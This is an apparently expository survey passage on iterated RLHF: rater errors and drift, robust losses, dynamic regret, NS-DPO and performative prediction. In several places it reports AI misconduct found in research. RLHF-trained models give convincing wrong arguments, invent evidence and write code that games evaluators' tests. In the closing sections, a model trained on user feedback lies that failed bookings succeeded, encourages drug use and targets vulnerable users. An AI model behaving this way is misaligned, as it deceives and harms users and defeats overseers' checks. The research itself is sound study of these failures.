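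For the questions, one scorer was a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and another was trained on users' general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The team chose this rule because its evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The rule's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two evaluators.

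After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged responses from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, could run the programs on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. The team sampled 250 questions per task and compared the verdicts with known answers.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong responses approved, before and after |
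|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the errors. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the models were trained, which is too many to attribute to a few gullible people.

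The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed at least one of the evaluator's tests. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than PPO itself, is the likely cause.

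No one judged new responses during training, so the experiment does not test iterated RLHF directly. But the evaluators' verdicts are the kind of labels that developers would collect in the next round. Adding them to the pool would reward many of the wrong answers that had just become more convincing. The models were also small and the time limits short by current standards, and people with more time or expertise might judge the answers more accurately.

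The same evaluators judged both sets of responses, so their standard may not have changed. A rater who accepts any program that passes three simple tests applies the same rule before and after training, but wrongly accepts more programs afterwards because the later policy produces more wrong programs that pass. A stationary labelling rule does not prevent these errors. Drift would instead mean that a rater judges the same response differently at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers one possible cause, a shift in the rater's state during annotation.

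AI judges can have a similar weakness. In *OSReward* (2026), language models judged from screenshots whether computer-using agents had finished their tasks. On one benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were approvals of failed runs. For runs longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, because the last five screenshots could not show whether a long task was complete.

### What each remedy restores

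**Repeated labels** reduce random errors. If raters pick the better response 74% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three picks it 83% of the time and a majority of five 89%. With many votes the rate approaches 100%, even if the true preference is only 90%, so majority votes recover the ranking but not the strength of the preference. Voting can make a shared error more common. If each rater approves a wrong answer 65% of the time, as in the first row of the table above, a majority of three approves it 72% of the time.

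Developers can also avoid pairs of responses that are close in quality. *AIR* (2025) found that DPO worked best when the two responses had moderately different scores and only one of them came from the current policy. Filtering out pairs that raters disagree on has a similar effect, but it would remove more and more data as the policy's responses become alike.

**Noise-robust losses** try to recover the scale. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that the flip rate η is known. Write ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for the usual loss, where z is the score gap in favour of the response labelled as the winner. The corrected loss is

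$$\tilde\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(z) - \eta\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\eta} = \ell(z) - \frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\,z$$

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. With η = 0.2 and labels that favour one response 74% of the time, the best-fitting preference probability is again 90%. The added term is linear, so the loss keeps the same curvature and remains convex for linear rewards, a property the no-regret argument depends on. However, the loss has no lower limit, so the scores must be bounded. The error bound grows by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2η), or 1.67 here.

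The correction works only if the flip rate is right. Labels that split 74 to 26 could come from a 90% preference with flips or from a 74% preference without them, and applying the correction in the second case would exaggerate the preference. Test questions with known answers can help developers estimate the rate, but raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on easy test questions. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. Its method ignores pairs whose estimated probability is one half and reverses labels that are more likely wrong than right. If raters and the model share a bias, though, the labels look reliable and the method does not correct them.

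**Corruption-robust bandits** make no assumption about which labels are wrong. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) describes an earlier result by Agarwal and colleagues for a fixed set of options. If an adversary corrupts C labels over T rounds, regret is at most of order

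$$R_T + C$$

where R_T is the best achievable regret without corruption. A hundred corrupted labels in a million rounds therefore add little. If raters misjudge a fixed 5% of comparisons in the worst possible way, C is 0.05T, and the bound on average regret never falls below a level of order 0.05. The guarantee protects against occasional bad labels but not against a permanent bias.

**Helping raters** can correct the labels themselves, so it is more promising for systematic errors. The simplest help is more time. In the passage task, the correct answers came from people who read without a time limit, and evaluators with three minutes often got them wrong. Wen and colleagues also list tools that break a task into parts, write tests, criticise a response or stage a debate, but they note that few studies had tried these tools on subtle, misleading errors.

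If developers know what the bias is, they can instead correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making the policy agree with false beliefs more often than it did at the start. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 brings agreement back from 88% to 50%. The policy still corrects the user no more often than it did before training, and the method requires a reliable detector of agreement.

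**AI labelers** are more repeatable than people. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts twice, and the two sets of labels had an agreement score of 0.99 out of 1. Agreement was 0.80 between that model and a GPT model, and much lower between either model and crowdworkers. The labels measured empathy, not preference, but they show that an AI labeler can have very little random noise.

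A rater can give repeatable labels that are wrong. In a simulation for *ABC-Align* (2026), a labeler with fixed scores gives more wrong labels as its scoring rule moves further from the true one. A second AI judge may not reveal the problem. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared judgments of whether research questions in astronomy had been resolved. Five AI models agreed with one another with κ between 0.20 and 0.71, but their agreement with a professional annotation team was only between 0.17 and 0.26. Two human readers agreed with a κ of 0.17, so the human labels are a poor standard. Even so, voting among models cannot correct mistakes that they all make.

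Personal preferences provide more direct evidence, because the user's own choice is the standard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge with access to a user's stored memories correctly predicted the user's choice between two answers only 59.6% of the time, even though the test used only pairs with a clear preference. AI judges favoured answers that drew on those memories much more often than users did. A small model trained on other users' choices reached 72.8%, so the human labels, though noisy, contained information that the AI judge had missed.

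## When the labelling standard changes

DAgger's regret bound holds even if raters change their standard every round. But the bound compares the learner with the best fixed model for all the labels so far, and after the standard changes, that model can fit raters' current preferences poorly.

Suppose raters prefer response A to response B 80% of the time for ten rounds, then 30% of the time for five, with equal numbers of labels in each round. Over all fifteen rounds, A wins (10 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.3)/15 = 63% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to all the labels therefore ranks A first, although raters now prefer B. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each response half the time, the new policy gives A 75% of the time. The best policy for the current standard would give A 16% of the time. If raters keep to the current standard, the combined labels will reach a tie only after another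 ten rounds.

The learner's regret hardly reflects the problem. If Follow-the-Leader starts by predicting 50% and sampling error is negligible, its log loss over the fifteen rounds is 10.24. The best fixed model predicts 63% throughout and has a loss of 9.86, so the regret is only 0.38. A model that switched from 80% to 30% when the standard changed would have had a loss of 8.06.

### Dynamic regret

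Dynamic regret replaces the single best model with a sequence of models u₁, …, u_N that can change from round to round. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, define it as

$$R_N(u_1,\dots,u_N) = \sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(x_i) - \sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(u_i)$$

where x_i is the learner's choice in round i. If all the u_i are the same, this is ordinary regret, which theorists then call static regret. In the example, dynamic regret against the model that switches is 2.18, almost six times the static regret, and 1.99 of it comes from the five rounds after the change.

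No learner can keep dynamic regret low against every sequence, because the standard might change unpredictably in every round. Bounds therefore depend on the path length, which is the total distance the comparison models move:

$$P_N = \sum_{i=2}^N \lVert u_i - u_{i-1}\rVert$$

In the example, the score difference between A and B falls from 1.39 to −0.85, so the path length is 2.23.

For convex losses with bounded slopes, and choices from a bounded region, Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm with dynamic regret of order

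$$\sqrt{N(1+P_N)}$$

and prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in general. Ignoring constants, a single change of 2.23 over 10,000 rounds gives an average regret of about 0.018. If the score difference instead moves by 0.1 every round, the path length grows with N, and the bound on average regret stays near 0.32 however long training lasts.

The algorithm runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and gives more weight to those with lower losses, so nobody needs to know the path length in advance. For 10,000 rounds it needs eight copies, which would take a lot of computing resources for a large reward model. Like the static bound, this algorithm's bound covers linear rewards but not neural networks.

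DAgger can still learn from an expert whose labels change and then settle. In *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019) measure regret against the final expert's labels, even though earlier versions supplied most of the data. This regret is at most the ordinary regret plus a term proportional to the total distance between each round's labels and the final expert's. If the labels converge, this extra term, averaged over rounds, tends to zero. In the rating example, if raters stay at 30%, the pooled rate after N rounds is 0.3 + 5/N, or 35% after 100 rounds. Pooling therefore recovers from a single change, though slowly. If the standard keeps moving, the average extra term need not tend to zero. The paper's experiments used a planning program as the improving expert, so they do not test how human raters change.

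### Forgetting old labels

Developers can recover faster by giving old labels less weight. A sliding window keeps only the last few rounds. Discounting multiplies each label's weight by a factor γ below 1 for every round that passes. The table shows where each method leaves the example after round 15. The last column shows how many equally weighted rounds would give about the same sampling error.

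| Labels used | Estimated preference for A | Policy's rate of A | Equivalent rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 63% | 75% | 15 |
| All, discounted with γ = 0.9 | 54% | 58% | 12.5 |
| All, discounted with γ = 0.7 | 38% | 28% | 5.6 |
| Last five rounds | 30% | 16% | 5 |
| Last round only | 30% | 16% | 1 |

The five-round window does best here only because it happens to start when the standard changed. With few labels per round, using the last round alone would give a very noisy estimate. Discarding older comparisons also worsens results when the standard has not changed. Wolf and colleagues used a simulated rater with a fixed standard, and pooling every comparison worked best.

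The right memory length depends on how fast the standard changes. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) shows that a sliding-window method has nearly optimal dynamic regret if the developer knows a limit on the total drift and uses it to set the window. A badly chosen discount can increase regret. In simulations for *Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025), a discounted learner's regret grew linearly even in a stable environment, because the learner never stopped exploring. The sliding-window version's regret rose sharply at each change and then levelled off.

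### Non-stationary DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to DPO. They let the true reward r(x, y, t) depend on the time t at which the rater made the judgement, and otherwise keep the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, NS-DPO, minimises

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{i+}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+}\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{i-}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i-}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

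where T is the present and t_i is the date of comparison i. With γ = 1, this is ordinary DPO.

The theory covers policies with d fixed features and assumes a known limit B on how far the optimal policy's weights move in total. Setting γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)) keeps the policy's shortfall in current reward to at most order d√B/n^{1/4} after n comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With B fixed, halving this bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons, whereas it takes four times as many at the usual 1/√n rate without drift. The guarantee also requires enough comparisons from every period and a reference policy that covers the features well.

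The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, trained on data with simulated drift. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the older comparisons and another labelled the newer ones, with the switch at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100. When the two models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old standard, and NS-DPO predicted current labels up to 20 percentage points more accurately. In another experiment, survey answers shifted gradually from American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that did not account for time. Adding the date to the prompt did not help much. When there was no drift, NS-DPO performed as well as DPO.

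These results measure how well the policies predict labels, which Tang and colleagues found in their experiments to have little relation to the quality of the policies' responses. For some tests, Son and colleagues also set γ with a formula that uses the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know. The training data were offline, so the experiments didn't test how discounting interacts with on-policy collection.

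Later methods forget more selectively or change other parts of training. *PEARL* (2026) considers the case where only some users change their preferences. If a fraction f of users reverse their preferences and the learner never adapts, expected regret grows each round by at least f times the average loss per interaction with those users. Forgetting only in the directions that changed preserves more of what the learner knows about everyone else. *ATLAS* (2026) updates DPO's reference policy during training. In a simplified model with linear rewards and a fixed set of responses, average dynamic regret tends to zero with regular updates, whereas a fixed reference can leave a persistent error. The proof does not cover the checks and approximations in the practical version of the method.

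### Why labels change over time

Discounting treats the newest labels as the best guide, which is sensible only if developers want to follow the change. The clearest case is a revised labelling guideline. If developers tell raters to stop rewarding length, the old labels reflect a standard that no longer applies. Published measurements of how labels in large preference datasets differ before and after such a revision appear to be scarce. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) comes close. It studies training and interfaces designed to make people's choices follow a chosen preference model, although its tasks involve sequences of decisions instead of chatbot responses. Developers know when they change a guideline, so they can relabel or drop old pairs instead of guessing a discount factor.

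Fatigue calls for the opposite treatment, because the older labels are better and a discounted reward model would give the most weight to labels made when people were tired. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9 in the late batches, with a clear trend for two of the three people, and agreement fell most steeply in those batches. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality also declined hour by hour when people compared language-model responses, though only five people used each labelling method.

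It can be hard to tell fatigue from a real change of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often on difficult ones. Some participants came to use fewer factors, which might reflect considered judgement or a shortcut. Others seemed to vary at random. For people whose answers and decision rules were both unstable, models trained on their choices became less accurate over time. Keswani and colleagues argue that developers should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from inattention, but developers cannot tell the two apart from the choices alone.

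*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on turnover and rising standards. It analyses 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs of models that had not changed. Visitors saw two anonymous responses and could choose one, call a tie or say that both were bad. They chose "both are bad" in 17.1% of votes, and for the same pair of models that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

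Turnover cannot explain all of this, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same visitor, and by 2.30 points when the same visitor judged the same pair. The site identifies visitors by network address, so what it counts as one visitor may be several people. Newcomers also became stricter over time, as the share among first recorded votes rose by 1.25 points a month. The increase remained after controls for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts.

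Rankings were much more stable. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. In the Bradley–Terry model, preferences depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so this kind of drift may do little harm to preference training if higher expectations lower every score by the same amount. Higher expectations can still change ratings and thumbs-up votes, and comparisons can change too if raters begin to care about different things, such as accuracy over length.

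For absolute ratings, Chen and colleagues suggest having people regularly rate some unchanged models. When they estimated each month's shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average monthly rise for a given model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points. In preference collection, a fixed set of old response pairs could serve the same purpose. If raters' choices on those pairs change, the standard has changed, and developers can measure the change instead of inferring it from new responses.

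### When the model changes its raters

So far the standard has changed independently of training. If the model also influences the people who judge it, collecting more labels can contribute to the change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the theory that Wolf and colleagues applied to iterated RLHF. In one of the paper's examples, a bank estimates that a borrower has a high risk of default and charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

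Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_k)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Convergence depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, as a multiple of the change in θ. The constant μ measures the loss's strong convexity, and S limits how quickly its slope changes with the model or the data. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

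$$\varepsilon < \frac{\mu}{S}$$

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εS/μ. If the data shift too much in response to the model, or the loss lacks either property, retraining can fail to converge.

A version of the paper's coin-flip example shows what a stable point is. Suppose a model predicts that raters will prefer the longer response with probability 0.5 + θ, and the raters, influenced by the model, actually prefer it with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. If the model starts by predicting 50%, retraining moves its prediction to 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and the prediction settles at 75%. There the prediction is correct, so retraining no longer changes it.

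But a model would have a lower prediction error if it predicted 83% instead of 75%. That would push the raters to 77%, and the average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183. The prediction is wrong, but it makes the raters' choices more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal points are close together when people react weakly to predictions. Both points are defined by prediction error, so neither shows whether the influence was good for anyone.

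In iterated RLHF, the data can react in two ways: the policy writes different responses, and raters may judge them by a different standard. The first reaction alone often breaks the condition, as it did in the experiments with restarted policies. Retraining on more than the latest round can help a little. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that using the last two rounds tolerates a reaction term about 15% larger than using the latest round alone, though the proof covers fewer cases once the history exceeds five rounds.

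There is little evidence on how strongly raters react. On Chatbot Arena, seeing stronger models in one comparison did not make raters harsher in the next. Because the site chose the models, this is close to an experiment, and it suggests that any effect on standards builds up slowly. The theory deals poorly with slow effects because it assumes that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of what raters saw before.

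*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and lets an AI system's actions change a person's reward function. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first hates them and gets a reward of −100. Once they have won him over, he gets a reward of 100 from each further one. A system that maximises his satisfaction, measured at each moment by his preferences at that moment, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Dynamic regret has the same problem, because it is measured in each round against the standard that holds in that round, even if the model created that standard.

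Using Bob's original preferences instead would avoid this result, but if he was already a believer when the developers learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, even if he later had doubts. Retraining might not help, because he would tell the developers that he was happy as he was. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF is closest to a third objective, the person's judgement after the interaction, which rewards the model for persuading the rater by any available means. They compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious. The strictest allows only policies that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no system at all, which in Bob's case means doing nothing.

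### Training on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from users it can influence. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations with users simulated by other language models, so the data were on-policy and the labels fresh. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval, and to claim that a failed booking had succeeded when users could not see the error.

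Most of these results do not involve drift. The simulated users followed fixed instructions, and the model found responses that they wrongly rewarded. The exception is a task in which users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Here the model earned better labels by changing the user's situation, although the researchers acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic.

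When only 2% of users in a therapy task rewarded harmful advice, the model also learned to give them such advice while behaving well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change. Mixing in safety data did little to prevent manipulation, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Having another model remove harmful conversations helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to the subtler tactic of talking users out of making the booking.

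Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. Williams and colleagues note an exception when raters hold the conversations themselves, as the crowdworkers did in Bai and colleagues' project. Their messages then reveal something about them, and the model can adapt its answer to the person about to label it.
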